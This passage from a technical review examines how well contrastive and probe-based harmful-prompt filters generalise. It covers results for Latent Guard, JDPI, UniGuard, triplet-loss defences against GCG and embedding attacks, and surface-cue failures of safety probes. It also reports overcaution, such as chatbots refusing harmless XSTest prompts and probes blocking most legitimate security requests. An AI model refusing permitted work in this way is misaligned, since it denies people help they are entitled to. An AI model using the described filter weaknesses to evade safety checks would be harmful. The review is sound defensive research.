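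Tone is another possible explanation for the good results. The instruction for the safe rewrites specified a "very positive" statement, so safe prompts may differ from unsafe ones in tone as well as harmfulness. A filter that relied on tone would do equally well on held-out concepts, because their safe prompts came from the same instruction.

Prompts from other sources are less likely to have this cue, and Latent Guard did worse on them. With the full list of trained concepts, its AUROC was 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.749 on I2P++, which combines unsafe image prompts with ordinary photo captions. It still did better than a safe/unsafe classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on the same data with the same architecture, with an accuracy of 79.4% versus 73.7% on Unsafe Diffusion and 70.1% versus 65.4% on I2P++. These accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Liu and colleagues tuned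 Latent Guard's threshold on each dataset, which an operator can't do for a hazard that nobody has seen yet.

### New datasets

Qiu and Li's detector, JDPI, comes closer to testing whether contrastive training can produce a general concept of harm, because its loss pulls all harmful inputs together. For a batch of pairs, the loss is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{p}\sum_{n} \exp\big[\lambda\,(s_n - s_p)\big]\Big)$$

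where $p$ runs over the matching pairs (two harmful inputs or two benign ones), $n$ runs over the mixed pairs, $s$ is a pair's cosine similarity and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The loss is low when every matching pair is more similar than every mixed pair, whatever harms the pairs contain.

On one dataset, the trained embeddings closely resemble the class collapse that Graf and colleagues' theorem predicts. Qiu and Li measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when points lie much nearer to their own group than to any other. The score was 0.91 for harmful against benign inputs and 0.22 for clusters within the harmful class.

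Qiu and Li trained a detector on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three without adjustment. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain single prompts, many of them written to get past safety measures. BeaverTails contains questions with answers, and the harmful requests in TomGibbs are hidden by word-substitution ciphers. The table gives the AUROCs. Its last row is for Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose guard model that Qiu and Li used as released. An asterisk marks the two transfers in which some prompts occur in both the development and test data.

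| Trained on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.98* | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.97* | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| BeaverTails | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| TomGibbs | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

JDPI averages 0.73 AUROC and 68% accuracy over the ten transfers without shared prompts. When it trains and tests on the same dataset, it beats Llama Guard by at least 0.17 AUROC, but it does better than Llama Guard in only six of the ten transfers. Much of what JDPI learned from each dataset was therefore specific to that dataset.

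Qiu and Li also transferred an ordinary classifier that used the same embeddings. JDPI's accuracy averaged 1.6 percentage points higher across all twelve transfers, which they interpret as greater robustness. But the two methods' average AUROCs differ by less than 0.01, so they differ mainly in where their thresholds fall. On average, JDPI missed 26% of harmful inputs and flagged 33% of benign ones, while the classifier missed 17% and flagged 47%. The contrast is greatest for detectors trained on TomGibbs, where JDPI flagged 35–42% of benign inputs and the classifier flagged 72–91%.

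A threshold from one dataset can also fail in opposite ways on others. With the same threshold, the JDPI detector trained on BeaverTails missed 58% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak and flagged 64% of the benign prompts in TomGibbs.

These transfers don't test unseen hazards. The four datasets share many harm categories, and Qiu and Li didn't withhold any category from training. Differences in format, disguise and labeling are more likely to explain the drop. The BeaverTails labels, for example, depend on the answer as well as the question, so the same question can appear in both a safe pair and an unsafe one. Such a large loss of accuracy on familiar harms is discouraging, but a detector could do badly on these transfers and still recognize stalking in a plain prompt.

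Qiu and Li also tried the opposite of collapse, adding a second training phase that split the harmful inputs into clusters and pushed the clusters apart. On WildGuardMix, the silhouette score within the harmful class rose from 0.22 to 0.89, while the score for harmful against benign inputs fell from 0.91 to 0.47. JDPI's AUROC on the same dataset fell slightly, from 0.986 to 0.961. They don't report how these encoders did on other datasets, where keeping the harms apart might have helped.

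### New formats

Pham and colleagues keep different harms apart from the start. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model turn each one into conversations, logs of an AI agent's actions and logs of several agents working together. With the original prompts and responses, this made 8,482 examples, which they used to fine-tune a small guard model called Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. The result is UniGuard. Its training combines three losses:

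- a classification loss for the safe and unsafe labels;
- a contrastive loss that matches different versions of the same case;
- a calibration loss that penalizes confidence in one version of a case if the model does badly on the other versions.

UniGuard was tested on three benchmarks with unfamiliar interfaces. ATBench consists of long agent logs in a new layout. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, each input comes with a policy, and the model must judge whether the behaviour violates it. The measure is F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are unsafe) and has a maximum of 100.

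| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard model | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Classification only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Classification and calibration | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| Classification and contrastive | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| All three | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

The full method gains 45 points over the original model, but ordinary classification training on the rewritten cases already gains 32. The contrastive loss adds 13 points without the calibration loss and 20 with it. The contrastive loss also changes the embeddings as intended. With it, the nearest neighbour was another version of the same case for 43% of examples from cases kept out of training, compared with 18% without it and 3% in the original model.

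A contrastive loss may not be necessary for this benefit. Pham and colleagues also tried a consistency loss, which uses no negatives and only encourages the model to make the same prediction for all versions of a case. The average F1 was 68.4, almost the same as with the contrastive loss. The benefit seems to come mainly from training on the same case in several formats.

Pham and colleagues also tried a loss that pulls every example towards a single prototype for its label. The average F1 was 49.6, lower than with classification alone. They conclude that one prototype for all unsafe cases is too coarse, because the cases involve different harms and tools. This is some evidence against pulling all harmful inputs together, at least when the formats are new.

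F1 favors models that flag many cases. If half of the cases are unsafe, a model that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7, which is about what UniGuard achieves on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench. Pham and colleagues don't report AUROC or false-positive rates for these benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how well UniGuard separates safe logs from unsafe ones. There is some sign that it can, since the version without the calibration loss reached an F1 of 87.5 on the 34% of ATBench cases where its confidence passed a set threshold.

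The agent logs in UniGuard's training data cover 14 types of failure, including leaks of protected information and actions without adequate approval. The benchmarks may well contain the same types. Pham and colleagues define a "content-unseen" test, in which the domain or the kind of violation is new, but they don't run one, and they say explicitly that they do not claim robustness to new safety domains.

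The two policy benchmarks come closer to testing unseen hazards, because a policy can forbid something that no training label covered. But the policy also describes what it forbids, much as Latent Guard's blocklist names each concept. Training on examples with policies from PolicyGuardBench raised F1 on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but by less than half a point on the other two, so it helped very little with other policies.

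### New attacks

Simko and colleagues use contrastive learning to change the language model itself, so that it can no longer give useful answers to harmful requests. Let $h_i$ be the original model's activation for a harmful example, $h'_i$ the new model's activation, and $\bar{h}'$ the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. For a benign example, the old and new activations are $g_j$ and $g'_j$. With a distance $d$ and margins $m_h$ and $m_b$, the two triplet losses are

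$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \big[\,d(h'_i, \bar{h}') - d(h'_i, h_i) + m_h\,\big]_+$$

$$L_{\text{benign}} = \big[\,d(g'_j, g_j) - d(g'_j, \bar{h}') + m_b\,\big]_+$$

Training moves each harmful activation away from its old position and towards the average of the other harmful activations. It keeps benign activations near their old positions and away from the harmful average. Another loss term keeps the model's word probabilities on benign inputs close to the original ones.

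Simko and colleagues draw the harmful activations together to make the model's answers uniform. If a request for malware and a request for a bomb lead to nearly the same activation, the model can't give a detailed answer to either, and may produce a refusal or nonsense instead. Circuit breakers, an earlier defence by Zou and colleagues, only pushes harmful activations away from their old positions and holds benign ones in place. Simko and colleagues prove that the circuit breaker loss is a special case of theirs, in which both distances to $\bar{h}'$ are set to zero.

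The triplet defence was trained on 10,000 harmful examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak and 10,000 ordinary conversations, then tested on requests from a separate benchmark, HarmBench. One attack, GCG, searches for text that makes the model comply when added to a request. The attack succeeded on 31% of requests to the original Llama 3 8B, 3% with circuit breakers and none with the triplet defence.

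A stronger attack changes the numerical representation of the input directly, which requires access to the model's weights. Simko and colleagues tried it on 41 requests, with six configurations for each, and had two automatic judges decide whether any of the answers was harmful:

| Model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT judge | Harmful answers, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 37 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
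| Circuit breakers | 12 | 37 |
| Triplet defence | 5 | 27 |
| Triplet defence with hard negatives | 2 | 31 |

They attribute the gap between the judges to the HarmBench judge, which tends to count an answer as harmful if it begins by complying, even when the rest is incoherent. The choice of judge matters even more for a second model, Mistral 7B, where the triplet defence did slightly better than circuit breakers under StrongREJECT (14 harmful answers against 17) but worse under HarmBench (40 against 35).

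When the two terms that use distance to the harmful average were removed from the defence, StrongREJECT counted 9 harmful answers from the Llama model. Restoring the term that draws harmful activations together reduced this to 3, and also restoring the term that separates benign activations from them raised it to 5. Drawing the harmful activations together probably helps, but these differences are small given that only 41 requests were tested.

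Simko and colleagues also translated 159 harmful requests and their answers into five languages and randomly capitalized letters in them. They measured how far each defence moved the activations for each altered version, as a fraction of how far it moved them for the original. The lowest fraction for each request averaged 0.80 for the triplet defence and 0.63 for circuit breakers, using Euclidean distance. The triplet defence carries over fairly well to new wording, although the measure doesn't show whether the model would refuse the translated requests.

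These results all concern new ways of asking for familiar kinds of harm. Simko and colleagues withheld no harm category from training, and WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak cover a wide range. Their checks for side effects also don't show how the defence treats matched negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The defended Llama model did about as well as the original on general knowledge and arithmetic, but such questions rarely resemble harmful requests. A model that also broke down on "How do I remove ransomware from my laptop?" could pass these tests.

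### Images

Contrastive training can also have the opposite aim, to make unsafe inputs look safe. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, fine-tune CLIP, a model that gives images and their captions similar embeddings, so that searches and image generators built on it produce less unsafe material. For an unsafe image $v$ with an unsafe caption $t$, they find the safe caption $\hat{t}$ closest in meaning to $t$ and minimize

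$$\log\big(1 + \exp[\cos(v, t) - \cos(v, \hat{t})]\big)$$

where the image and the captions stand for their embeddings. A picture of a gun on a table next to a child thus moves towards a caption about a child at a table with some food. An earlier method, Safe-CLIP, used fixed pairs, one of which matched this gun to a cake next to some fruit. Safe-CLIP lowered CLIP's accuracy on standard image classification by 22%, and Yousaf and colleagues recover up to 8% with their closer matches.

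NSFWCaps, built to test a contrastive safety encoder on new material, contains 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe examples based on a different image collection from the one used in training. The images and captions are new, but no kind of harm was deliberately withheld from training. The more completely training moves unsafe inputs in among the safe ones, the less useful the embeddings become for detection.

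*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* describes an alternative called HySAC, which keeps safe and unsafe content apart and can classify an image by its embedding's distance from a central point. In a retrieval test on seven categories of unsafe content, HySAC ranked the right match first in 43–77% of cases, compared with 11–34% for Safe-CLIP. The examples come from the test split of a dataset that also has a training split, so the categories were probably familiar, although the paper presents the result as generalization across topics.

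HySAC is also sensitive to small changes in its threshold. On a set of nude images, it missed 0.5% at a threshold of 0.52, 11% at 0.53 and 40% at 0.54. Lowering the threshold isn't a good solution, because at 0.52 HySAC flagged 44% of the safe images in a mixed set of 442 images.

### The kind of novelty in each test

Several of these tests change more than one thing at once. The table lists the main change in each. Unlike Feng and colleagues' benchmark, none of them introduces a new failure type.

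| Test | Main kind of novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard on synonyms of trained concepts | New wording | AUROC 0.914 |
| Latent Guard on held-out concepts | New harm category, but narrow and named on the blocklist | AUROC 0.944, or 0.913 with synonyms |
| JDPI from WildGuardMix to TomGibbs | New attack style | AUROC 0.83 |
| JDPI from WildGuardMix to BeaverTails | New format | AUROC 0.74 |
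| UniGuard on ATBench | New format | F1 66.4, up from 9.8 |
| UniGuard on PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench | New format, with a policy that may describe a new harm | F1 64.8 and 74.9, up from 4.3 and 56.7 |
| Triplet defence against GCG | New attack style | No successful attacks on Llama 3 8B |
| Triplet defence on translated and recapitalized requests | New wording | Activations move 80% as far as for the originals in the worst case |

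## Controlled tests for surface cues

Transfers between datasets change several things at once, whereas controlled tests change one property of the prompts and try to hold the others fixed. Researchers have mostly run them on activation probes without any contrastive training, so the results bear only indirectly on contrastive encoders. Four controls are especially useful:

- **A word-count baseline** is a simple classifier that sees only which words or short phrases occur in a prompt. If it matches the probe, the test can't show that the probe detects anything deeper than vocabulary.
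- **Removing the harm** but keeping the sentence form turns "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe that still flags the prompt is responding to something other than harm.
- **Paraphrasing the form away** keeps the content and changes the phrasing. If the probe's verdict changes, the phrasing mattered.
- **Pairing requests by topic** sets each harmful request beside a matched negative. A probe that detects only the topic gives both about the same score.

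### Word-count baselines

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen language models. Each probe learned to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless dataset, with above 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84–100% accurate on the same data, and usually above 95%.

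High accuracy on such a test is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harm. It doesn't show that the probe counts words either, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The baseline is more informative on data from a new source. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used eleven datasets of rule violations and unsafe content. They computed a difference of mean activations from ten datasets and tested it on the eleventh, leaving out each dataset in turn. The AUROC averaged 0.728, the same as for a classifier that used only word frequencies. But the two methods clearly used different information. The activation method did much better than the word-frequency classifier on regulatory cases (0.783 against 0.523) and much worse on legal questions (0.549 against 0.865).

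A surface cue can be as simple as a punctuation mark. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. The AdvBench instructions all end in a full stop and the Alpaca ones usually don't, so final punctuation alone separates them with an AUROC above 0.99. No HarmBench prompt in the study ended in punctuation, so a probe that had learned this cue would have missed them all. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before training.

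Such cues are hard to avoid when a dataset contains only one class. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 17 datasets, six with only malicious prompts and five with only benign ones. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and for most of the datasets, this determines the label. A probe trained and tested on a mixture of all the datasets had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin excluded each test dataset from training, the AUROC fell to 0.912. By Fomin's measure, 28–44% of the probes' most influential features were shortcuts, meaning that their weight shrank sharply or changed sign when one of the datasets was left out of training.

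### Removing the harm and changing the form

Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on altered prompts. They had GPT-4o, a language model, replace the harmful words in four datasets with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and the length. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these cleaned prompts, although a probe that detected harm should have let them pass.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts from two of the datasets, and the share the probes flagged fell to between 0% and 17%. The content was harmless before and after paraphrasing, so the drop must have come from the change in phrasing, which is good evidence that the probes relied on sentence form.

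The exact percentages for the cleaned prompts probably overstate the problem. They are too fine-grained to come from the held-out fifth of each dataset, so Wang and colleagues seem to have cleaned the training prompts as well. Many test prompts would then have been near-copies of prompts the probe had been trained to classify as harmful. GPT-4o also had instructions to choose replacement words that sound or look like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb", and some of the resulting prompts were presumably nonsense.

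A more serious gap is that they paraphrased only harmless prompts. A probe that treats everything unfamiliar as safe would also have let the paraphrases pass. The missing test is to paraphrase the harmful originals and see whether the probe still catches them. The nearest substitute is a test on HarmBench with probes trained on other datasets:

| | Same form as the unsafe training prompts | Different form |
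|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Nearly all flagged | 0–30.5% flagged (HarmBench) |
| Harmless prompts | 63–92% flagged | 0–17% flagged |

In this table, a prompt's form predicts the verdict much better than its harmfulness does. However, the HarmBench prompts differ from the training prompts in more than form.

### Did the probes learn to recognize questions?

For the HarmBench test, Wang and colleagues trained fourteen probes, two for each of seven language models. All the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes flagged between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench. Both sets contain only harmful requests, so random guessing would have flagged about half. The probes also flagged 5–21% of Dolly, a set of harmless prompts.

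A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these results. Nine of the fourteen probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench requests. A probe that ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would not do that at any threshold.

Simply flagging questions would produce this pattern. *BeaverTails* (2023) consists of questions with answers, and ForbiddenQuestions presumably consists of questions too, while Alpaca is mainly instructions. This rule would therefore separate the training classes well. It would pass AdvBench instructions such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally" as safe. It would also flag some ordinary questions in Dolly, such as "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?"

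This explanation also fits a result from Wang and colleagues, whose probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, usually in the last layer. Probes on the first layer still separated BeaverTailsEval from Alpaca with 94–98% accuracy. That layer has done little to combine the words of a prompt, so the probes may have needed only a question mark at the end to tell the datasets apart.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether the probes had learned to recognize questions. Rewriting the HarmBench instructions as questions would test this. If the same probes then detected them, sentence form would be the likely cause of the failure on the original instructions.

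The best evidence so far comes from a different training contrast. Llorente-Saguer's harmful and harmless training prompts were all instructions, so the directions could not learn to separate them by whether they were questions. Directions trained on 100 prompts of each kind had an average AUROC of 0.961 for separating HarmBench from Alpaca and 0.979 for separating it from a set of harmless questions. The comparison with Wang and colleagues isn't clean, because Llorente-Saguer used smaller models, combined the activations of all tokens and measured AUROC instead of accuracy. Even so, such a large difference suggests that the probes in *False Sense of Security* failed mainly because of the contrast in their training data, not because the models represent harm poorly.

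A contrastive encoder trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions could satisfy its loss by separating questions from instructions. A filter that relied on this cue would miss harmful instructions. The harms in HarmBench probably overlap with the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails, so the filter would miss familiar harms as well as unseen ones.

### XSTest and trigger words

Sentence form may also explain why two studies got opposite results on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the prompts to test whether chatbots refuse too much. One version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them, which the researchers attributed to oversensitivity to particular words.

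Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40–80% of the XSTest prompts. They also attribute this to trigger words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. But in *The Entanglement Wall*, probes that Schwarz (2026) trained on AdvBench and Alpaca flagged at most 1.2% of the same prompts.

Röttger and colleagues wrote every XSTest prompt as a question. Schwarz's probes had learned to flag harmful instructions, which differ in form from questions. Wang and colleagues don't specify the training data for their XSTest result, but if the harmful training prompts were again questions, their probes may have flagged XSTest prompts for their sentence form as well as their vocabulary.

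A low false-positive rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a probe uses context. Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by small edits, for example asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. The unsafe prompts are also questions and often contain the same trigger words. Comparing a probe's scores on the two sets would show whether it detects anything beyond these cues, but both studies used only the safe prompts.

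### Harmful and harmless requests on one topic

Schwarz's main experiment applies this idea on a larger scale. Language models drafted pairs of requests on the same topic, and Schwarz reviewed all of them by hand and kept 450. In each pair, one request asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. For example, one might be about deploying malware and the other about analysing it during an authorized investigation. (The actual requests are not public.)

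For each of five language models, Schwarz computed a difference-of-means probe from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. Each probe's threshold was the score that 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests exceeded. Schwarz applied each probe and threshold unchanged to the pairs. The table gives the results for the primary set of 70 pairs. The broad test compares 320 other AdvBench requests with the 250 safe XSTest prompts.

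| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

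The probes blocked between 68.6% and 98.6% of the harmless requests in these pairs. A security analyst could hardly use a product with such a filter, but a company that tested it only on XSTest would find almost no false alarms. On the other three sets of pairs, the probes blocked 46.5–100% of the harmless requests.

AUROC falls partly because the broad test is easy. It compares harmful instructions with harmless questions, so sentence form alone could separate most of them. Schwarz also trained two baselines on the same 200 requests, one using counts of words and one using counts of short character strings. They scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, which is close to guessing. The drop therefore also occurs in classifiers that don't use activations. The probes' AUROC fell less than the baselines' did, which suggests that the probes had learned something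 beyond vocabulary.

Although the probes blocked most harmless requests, they scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83–93% of pairs. This can happen because a pair's topic raises or lowers both scores. Suppose a probe gives 9 to a harmful request about malware and 8 to its harmless partner, then 6 to a harmful request about fraud and 5 to its harmless partner. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the harmless malware request scores above the harmful fraud request. The AUROC is therefore only 0.75, and any threshold that catches both harmful requests also blocks the harmless malware request.

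A small model gives a rough idea of how large this shared part is. Let the harmless member of pair $i$ have the score $t_i + e$ and the harmful member $t_i + d + e'$, where $t_i$ is common to the pair, $d$ is the effect of harm, and $e$ and $e'$ are independent noise. If $t_i$ and the noise are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then

$$\text{share of pairs ranked correctly} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\sigma_e^2}}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2)}}\right)$$

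where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The common part cancels within a pair but not between pairs. With Schwarz's results, it accounts for about 69% of the variance within each class for Llama and 46% for the larger Qwen model. The common part includes anything that the two requests share, such as length and style as well as topic.

Choosing a better threshold helps only somewhat. Schwarz selected new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23–33%, compared with 50% for guessing. More flexible classifiers trained on the same 200 requests made the opposite mistake. With their own thresholds, they blocked at most 21% of harmless requests but missed 33–80% of harmful ones.

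The harmful and harmless requests in each pair aren't perfectly matched. A language model found that they shared a topic in 93% of its judgements but were similar kinds of request in only 72%. A probe could have used the remaining surface differences to do better than it would on more closely matched pairs.

### Is the concept missing, or did training select something else?

These failures could support three conclusions, each of which requires different evidence:

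- **The probe used a cue.** Changing the cue changes the verdict, even though the harmfulness of the prompt stays the same.
- **The activations lack the concept.** No probe of any kind, however well trained, can separate harmful from harmless prompts in those activations once the cues are equal.
- **The concept is present but training did not select it.** A different probe on the same activations succeeds.

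Wang and colleagues' paraphrases support the conclusion that the probes used a surface cue, but they don't show that the activations lack a concept of harm. Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations and found that harmful prompts clustered with their cleaned versions. But the plot shows only the two directions in which the activations vary most, and harm could be represented along another.

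Wang and colleagues think the models understand harm. When they asked three of them directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were malicious, the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time. This shows that the models can judge harm when asked, but the question may cause a model to compute something it wouldn't otherwise. The test also left out the cleaned prompts, where surface cues and harm don't match.

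*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides causal evidence that models represent harm. It reports that shifting a model's activations along a "harmfulness" direction can make the model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, whereas shifting them along a separate refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the instruction. A probe could therefore miss a representation that the model uses.

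Schwarz's experiments also suggest that the concept was present. For three of the five models, Schwarz trained new probes on some of the 70 pairs. They reached AUROCs of 0.980–0.995 on the remaining pairs and 0.930–0.982 on 337 pairs from two other sets. Text-only classifiers trained with the same labels reached 0.908–0.955, so the pairs evidently contain verbal cues, perhaps words typical of legitimate work such as "audit". The new probes may have learned some of these cues. In a separate analysis, activations did not measurably improve on a text-only prediction, which seems inconsistent with the gap between the probes' AUROCs and those of the text-only classifiers. The new probes also read a different token position from the original ones, so their results don't prove that the activations at the original position contained the distinction.

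Two other comparisons avoid training on the pairs. In one, a logistic-regression probe trained on the same 200 requests and activations as the difference of means raised the AUROC on the pairs from 0.701–0.860 to 0.799–0.893. The activations therefore contained useful information that the difference of means did not capture.

The gain was larger with a broader training set. Schwarz used 3,008 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, none from the pairs, and computed a difference of means corrected for scatter, similar to the Fisher discriminant. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.945–0.974 on the 70 pairs and ranked every pair correctly. With a threshold set on the same 3,008 requests, it caught 94–97% of harmful requests in the pairs and blocked 16–26% of harmless ones, compared with 81–91% and 5–14% on the other three sets.

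This is probably the best evidence that the concept was present and the narrow training data did not select it. But along with the data, Schwarz changed the prompt format, the probe, and the way tokens were combined. Schwarz also chose this method for the threshold test after seeing that it ranked the pairs well. A word-count baseline trained on the same 3,008 requests would show how much of the improvement came from vocabulary.

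Neither study shows that the activations lack a concept of harm. A probe's success can also depend on where it reads them. In Fomin's experiments, a probe caught 43% of HarmBench at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the last token before the model's answer.

A control can also remove the concept along with the cue. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that probes could tell three types of reasoning apart with 100% accuracy. After they removed the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. But each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the dataset's effect also removed any average difference between the types. A linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to about chance whatever the model represented. The same would happen with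 harm if every harmful prompt came from one dataset and every harmless prompt from another.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Schwarz tested a contrastive encoder, for which it matters more whether the concept is missing or present but unused. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged, so a developer can always train a better probe on the same activations, but class collapse can remove a distinction from a contrastive encoder's embeddings. Latent Guard's matched safe prompts may have reduced this risk.

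A researcher could use Schwarz's pairs for a direct test by training a contrastive encoder on AdvBench and Alpaca, freezing it, and fitting a new classifier to its embeddings of half the pairs. If the classifier succeeds on the other half, the embeddings still contain the distinction. If it fails but a classifier fitted to the original language model's activations succeeds, contrastive training has probably removed the distinction.

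## Whether different harms share a direction inside language models

A probe trained on requests for weapons and malware could also catch a stalking request if all three shift a language model's activations in the same direction. Several studies have looked for such a shared direction. None trained a contrastive encoder, but contrastive training could pick up a shared direction in a pretrained model.

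### Why similar directions are weak evidence

Let $\mu_k$ be the mean activation for requests involving harm $k$, and $\mu_0$ the mean for safe prompts. The direction for harm $k$ is the difference $d_k = \mu_k - \mu_0$. Suppose a probe uses the direction $d_A$ for harm A, and a researcher tests it on harm B. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, then

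$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\|d_B\| \cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}\, s}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, $s$ is the standard deviation of the activations along $d_A$ within each class, and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, the AUROC is 0.92 if $d_B$ is four times as long as $s$, but only 0.64 if they are equally long. The cosine therefore doesn't determine how well a probe transfers.

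A more serious problem is that studies usually find each harm's direction by subtracting the mean activation of the same safe prompts. Suppose weapons requests, malware requests, gardening questions and the safe training prompts have mean activations of length one, all at right angles to one another. The weapons and malware directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, solely because both subtract the same safe mean. A probe using the weapons direction gives average scores of 1 to weapons requests, −1 to the safe training prompts, and 0 to both malware requests and gardening questions. It seems to transfer to malware because it scores malware requests above the safe training prompts, but it scores gardening questions just as high.

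A convincing test trains a probe on one harm, then checks whether the probe can distinguish a different harm from safe prompts that are also new to it.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons. They trained each probe to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten Alpaca prompts, using the outputs of one of Llama 3.1 8B's attention layers (the components that combine information from different tokens). Test accuracy averaged 90%. The researchers tested each probe on a tenth of its data, which is only two prompts if they split the data by prompt. If they split it by token, tokens from the same prompt could have appeared in both the training and test data.

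To count the dimensions that the 55 directions span, Shah and colleagues stacked the probes' weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest $m$ for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2} \geq 0.95$$

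In every layer but the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total. If the 55 vectors were equally long and equally similar to one another, this would require a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between any two of them.

That is much higher than the 0.5 in the gardening example, but a shared safe set can produce it too. The part common to all the directions only has to be about 19 times as large, in squared length, as the part specific to each harm. This common part could be harmfulness, or it could be the difference between the two datasets, since the harmful prompts came from a question-answering set and Alpaca consists mainly of instructions.

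Three of Shah and colleagues' other results suggest that much of the common part isn't harm:

- **New data.** They combined the probes into one classifier that flags a prompt if any of the 55 does, then tested it on 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school arithmetic problems. Accuracy averaged only 65%, although arithmetic problems hardly resemble harmful requests. The classifier did better on HarmBench in the middle layers. On a second model, Qwen2 7B, it passed most of the harmful requests as safe.
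- **Trigger words.** The ten highest-scoring words for the weapons probe included "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". Nine of the ten were also among the top ten for data theft, in a different layer.
- **A second direction.** After the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes were still highly accurate. The new directions were also nearly parallel to one another. The two datasets therefore differ in more than one way, and the first direction doesn't contain everything that separates them.

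Shah and colleagues also tested whether the shared direction affects the model's answers. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, Llama gave safe responses to 89. Removing the direction from the activations raised this to 91, and so did removing all 55 directions. Steering, which subtracts a multiple of the direction from the activations, raised the share of safe responses to as high as 100%, with a small loss of accuracy on general knowledge. The success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, fell from 94% to 50%.

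Steering a model strongly along a direction can change its answers even if the model rarely uses that direction when it isn't being steered. Removing the direction had little effect, which suggests that this may be the case here. Steering equally strongly along random directions would help show how much of the steering effect is specific to harm.

### Harm directions in the OLMo checkpoints

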